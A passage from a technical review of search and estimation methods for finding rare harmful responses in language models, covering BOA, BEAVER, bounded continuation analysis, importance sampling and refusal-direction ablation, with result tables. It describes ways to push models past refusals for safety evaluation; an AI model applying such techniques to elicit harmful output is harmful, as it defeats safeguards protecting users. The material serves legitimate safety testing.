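For ordinary chat models, the first round may be longer than necessary. Qi and colleagues found that most of the rise in harmful answers came from the first five tokens. Cutting the first round to 16 tokens, while still extending the 256 responses kept to 128 tokens, would reduce the total generated in the 64-response schedule from the equivalent of 208 full responses to 136.

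PDPS may not select well after 16 tokens, because activations that early in a response may not yet reflect how it will continue. Hajra and colleagues varied λ, temperature and top-p, but not the round lengths.

An evaluator could also test how much of the gain depends on selecting early by generating 208 complete responses, applying the same greedy selection and keeping 64. This would take as much compute as the 64-response schedule when all responses are long. If these 64 were as varied as the schedule's, the early rounds would add little for evaluators who mainly want variety.

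### Starting wide in mathematics and programming

Research on other tasks somewhat supports searching widely at first and narrowing later. In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026) gave every method the same number of output tokens for each mathematics problem. Their search builds a tree of partial solutions, and a separate model scores each step.

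Standard Monte Carlo tree search chooses where to continue by adding each branch's average score to a bonus for branches it has explored little. Miyamoto and colleagues multiply this bonus by the share of the budget that remains. With a budget of 20,000 tokens, the bonus has 75% of its full weight after 5,000 tokens and 10% after 18,000. As the budget shrinks, they also weaken the incentive to open new branches and add a growing bonus for branches closer to a finished answer.

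The table shows accuracy on the hardest problems of the MATH500 benchmark, averaged over budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens:

| Model | Repeated sampling | Standard tree search | Tree search that narrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |

Narrowing raised accuracy by four to five percentage points over standard tree search, but by only 0.7 to 3.3 points over repeatedly sampling complete solutions. Standard tree search did worse than repeated sampling on all three models, so branching alone doesn't guarantee a gain. The token count also leaves out the scoring model's work, and including it would make the tree searches look somewhat less efficient.

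The number of correct answers can grow faster than the number of problems solved. On a set of competition problems, with Llama-3.1-8B and 10,000 tokens per problem, the narrowing search produced 103 correct answers and standard tree search produced 21. But accuracy rose only from 3.9% to 7.2%, so many of the additional correct answers were probably repeats on the same problems. In a search for failures, the narrowing search could similarly produce many similar failures on a few prompts.

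*Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) is a closer parallel to failure search. Allamanis and Yin ask a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to find an input on which two programs behave differently. One such input shows that the programs are not equivalent, and running both programs on it confirms the difference. After an unsuccessful attempt, they give the model the programs' outputs and have it try again.

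Allamanis and Yin first ran a large search on 600 programs, with up to five new attempts after each unsuccessful one and a depth of five steps. The search found a difference for 449 of them. They then used those search trees to calculate how well schedules that use less computation would have done. A schedule that made one fewer attempt per branch at each further step reached a 90% chance of success with about a quarter of the computation that constant branching needed. Following several separate chains of attempts, with no branching after the start, did about as well as constant branching.

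The later experiments used a schedule with three attempts at the first step, two at the second step for each of those, and then one at the third and one at the fourth to continue each response. This takes at most 3 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 21 calls to the model. Branching into three attempts at every step would take up to 120.

The saving may not carry over fully to harmful responses. Each step in the programming task adds information from the programs' outputs, which makes depth more valuable than in a single response. Allamanis and Yin also count calls instead of tokens, and later calls are longer because they include the earlier attempts.

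Their schedule also discards much less than PDPS does. It opens fewer new branches over time but keeps up to six paths going until the last step, and the tree search for mathematics can return to a branch it passed over earlier. PDPS permanently drops 94% to 98% of its beginnings. The results from mathematics and programming are therefore better evidence for branching early than for discarding so many beginnings.

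## Can a search visit unlikely branches and still respect a probability limit?

PDPS draws its openings from the model's own distribution. With 1,024 openings, it has only about a 10% chance of reaching a branch that the model enters once in 10,000 responses. A search can reach such branches more often by deliberately choosing improbable tokens, but it may return failures so improbable that no user would see them. An evaluator who wants failures that could matter in practice needs to limit how improbable a response may be.

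### Why probability alone sends a search back to short prefixes

A natural way to apply such a limit is to keep a list of unfinished prefixes, always extend the most probable one, and stop when every remaining prefix is below the limit. But this method favors short prefixes, because adding a token can never raise a prefix's probability. A long prefix soon ranks below short ones that the search had passed over, and the search goes back to those.

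Suppose the model always chooses between two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The search extends the more probable prefix first, so it extends the unlikely first token (probability 0.2) before a prefix of ten likely tokens (probability 0.107). To get the most likely response past 20 tokens, it has to extend about 170 prefixes. To get past 50 tokens it has to extend about 140,000, and to get past 100, about ten billion.

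Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *BEAVER* to classify as much of the model's probability as possible as safe or unsafe. They prove that no other method can classify every sequence above a given probability with fewer runs of the model. The rule is much less useful for finding long harmful answers, because at the branching factor of 1.28 that Yang and colleagues measured, a typical prefix's probability falls below one in a million after about 56 tokens, when many answers have barely started.

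Ranking prefixes by the geometric mean of their token probabilities, as PDPS does, removes the penalty for length but also the probability limit. A response with one token of probability 10⁻⁹ and 99 tokens of probability 0.9 has a geometric mean of 0.73. By that score it looks like ordinary fluent text, although the model would enter that branch at most once in a billion responses.

### A limit that falls with length

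BOA, the system by Lin and colleagues, compares each response with ordinary responses of the same length. Let L_n be the average probability of the first n tokens in responses that are at least n tokens long. The lowest probability that BOA accepts for a response of n tokens is

τ(n) = ε × L_n

where the evaluator chooses ε. The main experiments use ε = 0.0001. If ordinary tokens have a probability of 0.8, L_100 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the floor for a 100-token response is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

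Lin and colleagues estimate L_n from harmless prompts, not from the prompt they are testing. Taken literally, their definition uses an arithmetic mean, which a few very predictable answers can dominate. Suppose the first 30 tokens of the answer have a combined probability of 0.9 for one harmless prompt in ten, and near 10⁻⁹ for the other nine. The average is then 0.09 and the floor is 0.000009, which would exclude the answers to nine out of ten harmless prompts.

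BOA starts by drawing ten plain samples. If a prompt has a failure probability of 0.1, at least one of the ten will be a failure about 65% of the time. If none of them is a failure above the floor, BOA begins a priority search. It takes the prefix at the top of a queue, extends it separately with each next token that the decoding settings allow, and drops any extension that falls below the floor. It then generates up to ten trial continuations of up to 200 tokens from each remaining prefix.

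In these trials, BOA chooses evenly among permitted tokens for only the first 20 positions, so that the rest of the text stays coherent. A judge model scores each trial from 1 to 10, and the average score sets the prefix's place in the queue. If a trial is a failure, BOA returns it and stops.

The search therefore uses probability only to decide whether to keep a prefix, and uses the harm score to decide the order in which it explores them, so a long prefix isn't ranked lower just for being long. BOA tries only tokens that the decoding settings allow, so any failure it finds could also occur under those settings. For Llama 3.1 8B, the settings were a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9.

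BOA applies the floor at every step, which weakens its negative results because a response can be below the floor early on and above it by the end. Suppose the floor is 10⁻⁵ after five tokens and 10⁻¹⁴ after 100. A harmful response with an unusual opening has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ after five tokens, and each of its next 95 tokens has a probability of 0.9. The complete response has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, far above the final floor, but BOA would have dropped it at the fifth token. BOA can therefore miss failures that have a rare opening followed by predictable text, which are just the kind that such a search should find.

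### BOA against sampling and beam search

Lin and colleagues compared BOA with independent sampling and ordinary beam search on 128 harmful requests and eight models. The two simpler methods stopped when they found a failure or had processed as many tokens as BOA. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of prompts:

| Model | Sampling | Beam search | BOA |
|---|---|---|---|
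| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 117 | 108 | 122 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 18 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 12 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41 | 42 | 44 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18 | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 18 | 15 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 6 | 4 | 10 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the discovery rate was 11.7% with sampling, 14.1% with beam search and 24.2% with BOA. This was by far BOA's largest gain over sampling on any of the eight models. Across all eight, BOA found a failure on 47 more prompts than sampling did, and Llama 3.1 8B accounts for 16 of them.

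On six of the models, BOA leads sampling by only three to five prompts. The paper reports a 79.8% improvement for Llama 2, but this is a rise from five prompts to nine. Leads this small could easily be luck. Even if BOA succeeded on every prompt where sampling did, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided 6% to 25% of the time, by a two-sided sign test. Luck is a harder explanation to accept for the leads on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, and for BOA coming out ahead on all eight models. The advantage is probably real, but small for most models.

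Lowering the floor raised the discovery rate on Llama 3.1 8B:

| ε | Discovery rate | Prompts out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.50% | 16 |
| 0.0001 | 24.22% | 31 |
| 0.00000001 | 31.25% | 40 |

With ε at 1, BOA accepts only responses at least as probable as the average ordinary one, and it found failures on about as many prompts as sampling did. So nearly all of its advantage on this model came from less probable responses. Lowering the probability floor also leaves many more paths to search in the same ten minutes, which could have reduced the number of failures found. The number rose instead, which is decent evidence that many of this model's failures are on improbable paths.

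### Searches that ran out of time

When BOA finds no failure, it has either tried every path above the floor or reached its ten-minute time limit. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search timed out on 89 of 128 prompts (69.53%), found failures on 31, and finished without finding one on the other eight. On the 70B version, it timed out on 53 prompts, found failures on 17, and finished without finding one on the other 58.

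The larger model was easier to search because its tree was narrower. BOA had about 1.77 permitted tokens per step for the 70B model and 2.33 for the 8B model. The average refusal was about 12 tokens long for the 70B model and 23 for the 8B model. A tree with 1.77 choices at each of 12 steps has about 950 paths, and one with 2.33 choices at each of 23 steps has about 280 million. This comparison is very rough, since the number of choices varies along each path, but it shows that small differences in breadth and length can make a complete search impossible.

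The number of timeouts also depends on the implementation, since a faster one would complete more searches on the same model. Lin and colleagues raised the average number of sequences that BOA judged per prompt from about 990 to about 9,700 by filtering out obvious refusals, judging responses in batches and reusing earlier results.

Lin and colleagues suggest that developers could use BOA to prove that no harmful response exists above a chosen probability. They also describe it as a tool for falsification rather than a formal verifier, which seems the better description. Because BOA can time out and drops some prefixes early, a search that finds no failure is only weak evidence of safety.

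### Does a floor of 0.0001 mean one response in 10,000?

Lin and colleagues use ε to compare the probability of one exact text with that of other texts. This definition doesn't support their claim that setting ε to 0.0001 corresponds to failures that may appear once in every 10,000 generations. In the example above, a 100-token response at the floor has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the model would produce that text about once in 50 trillion responses.

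How often users see any harmful answer depends on how many wordings it can take. If M different harmful responses all have a probability of ε × L_n, the chance of getting one of them is

M × ε × L_n

This equals ε only if M is 1/L_n, or about five billion in the example. Roughly, this requires harmful answers to have as many equally likely wordings as ordinary answers do. A harmful answer appears once in ten million responses if there are only a thousandth as many wordings, and once in a hundred if there are a hundred times as many. An evaluator who finds a response at the floor therefore learns very little about p.

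A limit on the probability of a branch is easier to interpret. An evaluator could extend every prefix with a branch probability of at least 0.0001 until it is ten tokens long, then let the model continue as usual. Any failure found this way lies in a branch that the model enters at least once in 10,000 responses on average, however long the response is.

The number of such branches is manageable. A response can begin with only one prefix of a given length, so the probabilities of all prefixes of that length add up to at most one. If ordinary refusals account for 99% of the probability, the remaining 1% can contain at most 100 ten-token prefixes above the limit. Sampling ten continuations from each would take at most 1,000 responses.

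This search is my own suggestion, and I know of no test of it on language models. It would miss failures spread over many openings that each have a probability below the limit. In the earlier example, each of the 1,000 rare openings had a branch probability of 0.00001, so the search would skip all of them, even though together they make up 1% of responses.

### Lower bounds with no sampling error

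BOA stops after one failure, whereas Nazeri and colleagues keep adding up probabilities to raise their lower bound on p.

The proof is short. Suppose a search has found several harmful prefixes, and none of them is the beginning of another. No response can start with two of these prefixes, so the chance that a response starts with one of them is the sum of their probabilities. On Nazeri and colleagues' assumption that a harmful prefix stays harmful however it continues, every such response is a failure. The unexplored part of the tree can contain more failures but can't remove the ones already found. Therefore

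Σ P(y_i) ≤ p

where y_1, y_2 and so on are the harmful prefixes. If the judge might change its verdict as a response continues, the same argument works with complete responses instead of prefixes.

The bound has no confidence level because it involves no random sampling. It can only rise as the search continues. It holds however the search chooses where to look, though a poor guide makes it lower than it might have been.

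Nazeri and colleagues choose which prefix to extend next by computing

score = (b/n + Σ cos_l) × P(y)

n is the number of tokens in the prefix y, and P(y) is its probability. The term cos_l measures, from −1 to 1, how closely the model's activations at layer l point in the direction associated with harm, and the sum runs over all layers. The constant b gives short prefixes a bonus, so the search can still explore those whose activations don't yet point towards harm. Without the bonus, those prefixes would have negative scores, and a smaller P(y) would raise their rank instead of lowering it.

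The factor P(y) again favors short prefixes over long ones. In a model with 32 layers, the sum of cosines lies between −32 and 32, so it might be several times higher for a promising prefix than for an unpromising one. But 30 extra tokens with a probability of 0.8 each reduce P(y) about 800-fold. Nazeri and colleagues therefore use only half of the budget for the ranked search. With the other half, they repeatedly take the highest-scoring unfinished prefix and add the most likely next token until the text is harmful or reaches 128 tokens.

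### How useful the bounds are

The table shows Nazeri and colleagues' results at temperature 1.0 and top-k 20, with a budget of 1,000 tokens for each method. The sampling column gives the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval.

| Model and subject of the request | Interval from sampling | Lower bound from search |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosives | 0 to 28.4% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosives | 0 to 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
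| Llama 3.2 3B, Wi-Fi intrusion | 0 to 9.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, bank robbery | 0 to 11.9% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explosives | 0 to 6.8% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bank robbery | 0.06% to 13.1% | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wi-Fi intrusion | 2.7% to 23.5% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first five rows, sampling found no failures and so gave a lower limit of zero, while the search gave a positive one. But 1,000 tokens were enough for at most about 95 complete responses in these experiments, too few to estimate the rate of failures rarer than one in a hundred. The results show that the search can find failures that a few dozen samples miss, but not how it would compare with 10,000 samples.

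When sampling did find failures, it gave much better lower limits. For Llama 3.1 8B, sampling's limit was about 77,000 times the search's limit on the bank robbery request and nearly 50 trillion times on the Wi-Fi request. The search only adds up the tiny probabilities of the harmful texts it finds, while a sampled failure is evidence about the total probability of all harmful texts, including those nobody has seen.

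Without top-k or top-p, a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so p is always positive and a lower bound on it is informative only because of its size. If the model answers a prompt a million times a day, a bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷ means at least one failure every two or three days on average. A bound of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ guarantees an average of only one failure in about 90,000 years.

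The search also uses more computing than its 1,000-token budget includes. The budget counts only the prefixes that the search extends, but to score a new prefix, the evaluator has to run the model on it and read its activations. With top-k at 20, each extension can create 20 prefixes to score. An unrestricted model also has to generate the 128 example responses that define the harmful direction. If each is 128 tokens long, they add about 16,000 tokens.

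The search revealed a weakness that would be hard to find by sampling. In one test, it found a token that was consistently among the ten most likely despite its low probability, and whenever the search chose it, harmful responses followed. An evaluator could use such a finding in retraining even if the numerical bound were negligible.

The bound is certain only for what the judge measures. In most of these experiments the judge was a word list, and the list for one request about bank robbery includes everyday words such as "fire".

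### When top-k changes the probability

Nazeri and colleagues restrict each step to the k most likely tokens. The usual rescaling then makes each remaining token more probable than it was in the full distribution, so the bound may apply to the rescaled probabilities rather than the original ones. If the top k tokens account for 98% of the probability at every step, rescaling makes a 100-token response about 7.5 times as probable.

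A bound from rescaled probabilities holds for a model that uses the same top-k setting, but it may exceed the true p for a model that samples from every token. Nazeri and colleagues describe an algorithm that takes the next-token distribution at a given temperature and top-k, but they don't say whether it rescales that distribution. It is safest to read each bound as applying only to the temperature and top-k value in the experiment.

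The bounds would be more general if the search still considered only the top k tokens but multiplied their original probabilities instead of the rescaled ones. Each original probability is no larger than the rescaled one, so the resulting sum is a valid lower bound both with that top-k setting and without it. The bound still applies to only one temperature.

### Adding an upper bound

As Wadhwa and colleagues point out, a lower bound on p can show that a prompt is unsafe but never that it is safe. BEAVER gives both bounds. It works with every token in the vocabulary and the original probabilities at temperature 1, so top-k doesn't complicate the result. If the complete responses judged harmful have a total probability of U, and the prefixes still to be explored have a total of R, then

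U ≤ p ≤ U + R

Extending the most probable prefix makes sense here because the aim is to reduce R. Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a sampling-based method in tests of privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text, using five open models. They call a prompt risky if its failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. BEAVER certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as the sampling-based method, while running the models fewer times. They also report that it certified more prompts as risky than Nazeri and colleagues' method did on the same budget.

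These are good results for prompts that fail fairly often, but the upper bound is much harder to lower for rare failures. To show that p is below 0.001, a search has to classify outputs that hold at least 99.9% of the model's probability, since anything unexplored could be harmful. That may be feasible if the model nearly always gives one of a few short refusals. If its answers are long and varied, most of the probability is spread over texts that the search will never finish, so R stays close to one.

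### Keeping only the likely branches

A search can also limit the size of the tree in advance. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduced LLMChecker, a tool that does this with two settings, α and k. At each step, it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least α or until it has k tokens. It assigns the probability of all the other tokens to a single end state, without rescaling the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. Software for checking probabilistic systems then calculates the chance that the remaining tree reaches a given kind of text.

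Gross and colleagues checked short continuations for gendered words, sentiment, readability and copying from a novel. They found that the three most likely tokens held, on average, over 90% of the probability in Google's Gemma models. Even so, the trees grew quickly. With α at 0.8 and k at 15, one tree for Mistral-7B had about 260,000 states after five tokens and took more than 13 hours to build and check.

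Lowering k shrinks the search tree but can miss some of the probability being measured. On a two-token continuation from Gemma-2B, with α at 0.9, Gross and colleagues measured a probability of 0.005 for male-associated words when k was 32,000, and 0.004 when k was 9. The smaller tree had about a twentieth as many states and lost around a fifth of the measured probability, although rounding makes that fraction uncertain.

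In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to harmful requests and call it bounded continuation analysis. They set α to 0.99, k to 2 and the depth to eight tokens, so the tree has at most 2⁸ = 256 leaves. A judge model labels the text at each leaf, and the method adds up the probabilities of the leaves labeled harmful. We call this total the harmful mass.

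The method takes little computing because it extends all prefixes of the same length together. It needs at most 255 extensions in eight rounds, about as many token predictions as one or two ordinary answers. Judging 256 leaves could take more computing than generating them.

On 100 harmful requests without adversarial rewording, greedy decoding produced no failures from any of the four models. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless found some harmful mass in all of them:

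| Model | Harmful mass on direct requests |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 |

The difference between Mistral and the others is large, but a test with one greedy response per request would miss it. The judge is given only the first eight tokens, and a model that starts to comply may still refuse or give a harmless answer later, so 0.211 doesn't mean that Mistral would give a harmful answer about one time in five.

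Kapoor and colleagues tested whether the harmful mass predicts how often complete answers are harmful. They put 30 requests into each of 18 adversarial templates, drew 100 independent samples for each of the resulting 540 prompts, and used a different judge to label the samples. They then compared the harmful mass with the share of harmful samples using rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the prompts in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.534 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.733 for Qwen2.5-7B.

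Choosing the template with the highest harmful mass for each request produced 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful samples as choosing a template at random. This is evidence that eight tokens can help an evaluator decide which prompts to test further. A different judge scored the samples, so the correlation is unlikely to come only from shared judging errors.

But the test provides little evidence about rare failures. The templates were designed to make models fail, and the study doesn't report the same correlation for direct requests. With only 100 samples per prompt, the test also can't distinguish a failure probability of 0.001 from one of 0.00001.

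Another result suggests that harmful mass is better for guiding a search than for judging its outcome. Kapoor and colleagues used it to guide an automated search over prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. The search found at least one successful prompt in 58.3% of runs. When they also used harmful mass to choose which prompt to return, the chosen prompt succeeded in only 24.1% of runs.

### What the cut leaves out

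If two tokens or fewer always reach the 99% threshold, the tree keeps at least 0.99⁸, or about 92%, of the probability after eight steps. But when the top two tokens hold less than 99%, the method still keeps only two, and the guarantee no longer applies. The tree keeps 43% if the top two hold 90% at each step, and 17% if they hold 80%.

As with BEAVER, the true probability that the judge would label the first eight tokens harmful can be anywhere between the harmful mass and the harmful mass plus the probability the tree left out. An evaluator who reports a harmful mass of 0.002 should also report how much of the distribution the tree covered, because with 90% coverage the true probability could be as high as 0.102.

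The missing probability includes the branches that a search for rare failures needs. If the three openings for the invented prompt from the start differ in their first token, bounded continuation analysis would keep the plain refusal (0.95) and the refusal with general remarks (0.049). It would drop the direct answer (0.001), which contains nearly half of the failure probability.

When the model gives one token a probability of at least 0.99, the method keeps no alternatives. Safety training can make a model this confident about the first word of a refusal, so the method prunes most severely on the prompts that the model refuses most reliably. Raising α and k would keep more branches, but five choices per step would produce about 390,000 leaves after eight tokens.

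Searching deeper also takes a lot of compute. Two choices at each of 20 steps give about a million leaves, and many refusals are longer than 20 tokens. The method therefore can't find a response in which the model refuses for a sentence and then complies, even when every token is likely.

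## Can a search that favours rare branches still say how rare a failure is?

The raw failure rate in a broad search can be higher or lower than the true failure probability. In the eleven-branch example with ten samples per opening, if one rare opening fails half the time, the true probability is 0.05% and the raw rate is about 91 times that. If the failures follow the refusal opening instead, the raw rate is about 11 times too low.

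To correct the count, the evaluator multiplies the failure rate observed in each branch by the branch probability q and adds the results. Five failures in ten samples from an opening with q = 0.001 contribute 0.001 × 5/10 = 0.0005, which is the true value. This weighted sum equals p on average for any fixed division of the samples, as long as every branch that contains failures gets at least one sample.

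The division does affect how far a single estimate is likely to be from p. The standard error is the square root of the sum of q² × h × (1 − h) / n over the branches, where n is the number of samples in a branch. For 110 samples it comes to:

| Allocation | One rare opening fails half the time (p = 0.0005) | Refusal opening fails 1% of the time (p = 0.0099) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.0021 | 0.0094 |
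| Ten per opening | 0.00016 | 0.031 |
| 100 for the refusal, one for each rare opening | 0.0005 | 0.0099 |

Equal allocation makes the error 13 times smaller in the first case and more than three times larger in the second. In the second case, ten samples from the refusal opening contain no failure 90% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. A single failure among the ten gives an estimate of 0.099, ten times the true value. The allocation in the last row raises the error only slightly in the second case and still cuts it to a quarter in the first.

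Estimating p and finding a failure can require opposite allocations of samples. The standard error is smallest when the number of samples in each branch is proportional to q × √(h(1 − h)). If responses with the refusal opening fail 1% of the time and those with one rare opening fail half the time, this rule puts over 99% of the samples in the refusal branch. Someone who only wanted to find one failure would start with the rare opening.

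### The importance-sampling estimate

Many searches change the probability of every token instead of choosing among a few fixed openings. Importance sampling extends the same correction to them by weighting each response separately. Let P(y) be the model's probability of a response y, G(y) the search's probability of producing it, and f(y) equal to 1 if the response is a failure and 0 otherwise. After N responses from the search, the estimate is

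(1/N) × Σ f(y_i) × P(y_i) / G(y_i)

The average value of each term is the sum of G(y) × f(y) × P(y) / G(y) over all responses. G(y) cancels, leaving the sum of f(y) × P(y), which is p. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it equals p on average over many runs.

The cancellation works only if G(y) is above zero for every failure the model can produce. Angell and colleagues require this for every response, which is stricter than necessary because responses that aren't failures add nothing to the sum. If the search can't reach some failures, the estimate will on average equal p minus the total probability of those failures.

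The ideal search would produce only failures, each in proportion to its probability under the model. Every weight would then equal p, so a single response would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this search without already knowing p, but a good search has to produce failures often, and produce the different failures in roughly the same proportions as the model does.

An unbiased estimate protects better against overstating p than against understating it. The estimate can't be negative, so if it exceeded 20 × p in more than 5% of runs, its average would be above p (Markov's inequality). An evaluator who obtains 0.001 can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.00005, even if the weights are very uneven or the search misses some failures. Unlike the sound bounds from adding up harmful prefixes, this lower limit has to allow for sampling error. No similar argument gives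 an upper limit. The lower limit is valid only if the evaluator fixes the search settings and the number of samples before drawing the samples used in the estimate.

### Why long responses make the weights unstable

The weight of a response is the product of P/G over its tokens. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that even modest differences between P and G at single tokens can build up over a long response.

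Suppose each token that the search draws has a ratio of either 1.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. The ratios average 1, and so do the weights of complete responses. But after 200 tokens the typical weight is only 0.96 to the power 100, or about 0.017. Roughly half of the average comes from the 0.3% of responses with the largest weights, and about three in four runs of 100 samples contain none of those responses. Most runs would therefore give an estimate that is much too low, and a few would give one that is much too high. The variance of the weights is about 1.04 to the power 200, so matching the precision of equal weights would take about 2,500 times as many samples.

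The other danger is that the search rarely produces a kind of failure that is relatively common in the model. Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this under-coverage. Suppose p is 0.001 and nine tenths of it comes from responses that refuse and then comply, but the search produces such responses only once in 100,000 samples. A run of 1,000 samples misses them 99% of the time and gives an estimate near 0.0001. If one turns up, its weight is about 90, and the estimate jumps to about 0.09.

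A common check is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of samples if all weights are the same and falls towards one if a single weight dominates. But it uses only the responses that the search has drawn, so in the example, the 99% of runs that miss most of the failure probability could still have a high effective sample size.

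Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe an extreme form of this problem in estimation over prompts, where importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero. They argue that comparisons of methods should account for the different consequences of overestimates and underestimates. For a serious failure, an estimate ten times too low is probably worse than one ten times too high.

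### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues search for failures using an altered copy of the target model. For harmful requests, they compare the model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal. They then remove part of that direction from the activations at every layer and token, which makes the copy more likely to comply. For sycophancy and hallucination, they add a direction associated with each trait.

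Two further adjustments keep the copy close to the original model: mixing the two models' next-token probabilities, with a share α for the original, and switching to the original model after a chosen number of tokens. With mixing, the search's probability for each token is at least α times the original's, so no token ratio can exceed 1/α. After the switch, every ratio is 1. With α at 0.5 and a switch after ten tokens, no weight can exceed 2¹⁰ = 1,024, however long the response. Without the switch, the limit for a 200-token response would be 2²⁰⁰.

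This design suits models with shallow safety alignment, because the original model can finish a harmful answer that the altered copy has begun.

Angell and colleagues choose the strength of the alteration, the mixing share and the switching point by first generating responses with random settings on a tenth of the requests. They weight the failures they find, pick the settings under which those failures are most likely, and use those settings for all requests.

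They compared 1,000 samples per request from the altered copy with 10,000 plain samples, and the estimates mostly agreed. They report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 0.0001. With 500 plain samples, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is about 5%. The saving in computation is somewhat smaller, because the evaluator also has to choose the settings and compute the original model's probability of each response.

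The comparison leaves out requests with no failure among the 10,000 plain samples, so it is weak evidence about probabilities much below 0.0001. One estimate for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check by plain sampling. The high estimates have better support, because plain sampling on the reworded requests with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner, as predicted.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues alter the model's weights instead of its activations. They train a copy of the model with a smooth score that rises as a response gets closer to the event, so they don't need any examples of the event to start. They penalise the copy for departing too far from the original at each token, and adjust the strength of the penalty according to the effective sample size.

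They tested this on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, using more than 300 events whose probabilities they could estimate independently. For events that depend on particular tokens appearing and have probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, averaged across events.

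That is a very good result for such rare events, but harmfulness is harder to express as a smooth score than the presence of a token. A score that rewards only the most obvious kind of harm could cause the same under-coverage that the penalty is meant to prevent.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) guide the search at each token with a learned "twist function", which ideally gives the failure rate h of every prefix. The search multiplies the model's probability for each next token by the twist value of the resulting prefix, then rescales the products to sum to one.

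With a perfect twist function, the search would choose the next token w with probability

P(w) × h(prefix + w) / h(prefix)

The ratio P/G at that token is then h(prefix) / h(prefix + w). Multiplying these ratios along a response cancels every h except the first and the last. The first is the failure rate before any token, which is p, and the last is 1 because the response is a failure. Every response therefore has a weight of exactly p, as in the ideal search.

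A learned twist function is only approximate, so the weights of unfinished responses become increasingly unequal. Sequential Monte Carlo therefore generates many responses in parallel and resamples them at intervals. Resampling copies unfinished responses with large weights and often drops those with small weights, so less computation goes to responses that would hardly affect the estimate. The final estimate is multiplied by the average weight before each resampling step, which keeps it unbiased.

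Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues learn the twist function with a method they call contrastive twist learning, which raises the function's value on prefixes of responses with the wanted property and lowers it on prefixes that the current function favours too much. If the only signal is whether a complete response is a failure, the training needs examples of failures, and finding those may be the problem the search was meant to solve. A classifier that gives partial credit can help, as long as responses with higher scores are closer to failing.

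They also show how to check the quality of the search. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate of p is at most ln p on average, which gives a lower bound, and a genuine sample with the wanted property gives an upper bound. A large gap between the two means the search is poor. To get the upper bound for a rare failure, the evaluator would need at least one failure drawn from the model's own distribution, which could take a lot of plain sampling.

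### Splitting and merging partial responses

Weighted ensemble sampling, the method by Liu and colleagues that gives each group of unfinished responses about the same number of continuations, never changes the token probabilities. Suppose the search starts 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 0.001. At the first pause, 990 look safe and ten look dangerous, so the search sorts them into two groups and continues 500 responses from each. The 500 in the safe group share its total weight of 0.99 equally, so each has a weight of 0.00198. The dangerous group grows from ten responses to 500, which share its total weight of 0.01, so each has a weight of 0.00002. A failure from the dangerous group therefore adds only 0.00002 to the estimate of p.

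This resampling is unbiased because it leaves the expected weight of every prefix unchanged. Let a group have total weight W and n places. The search fills each place by drawing a prefix from the group at random, choosing a prefix of weight w with probability w/W, and gives the copy a weight of W/n. The expected total weight on copies of that prefix is n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w. This holds even if the groups are useless for predicting failure.

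A precise estimate still requires good groups. Liu and colleagues group prefixes by their activations early in the response, when there is too little text for a harm score to be informative, and switch to the score later. This works best if the path to a failure has several moderately unlikely steps, because the search can copy the promising prefixes after each one. The search can't copy an opening that none of the responses contain. With 1,000 parallel responses, an opening that the model enters once in a million times appears by the first pause in only about 0.1% of runs.

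### The methods on an equal budget

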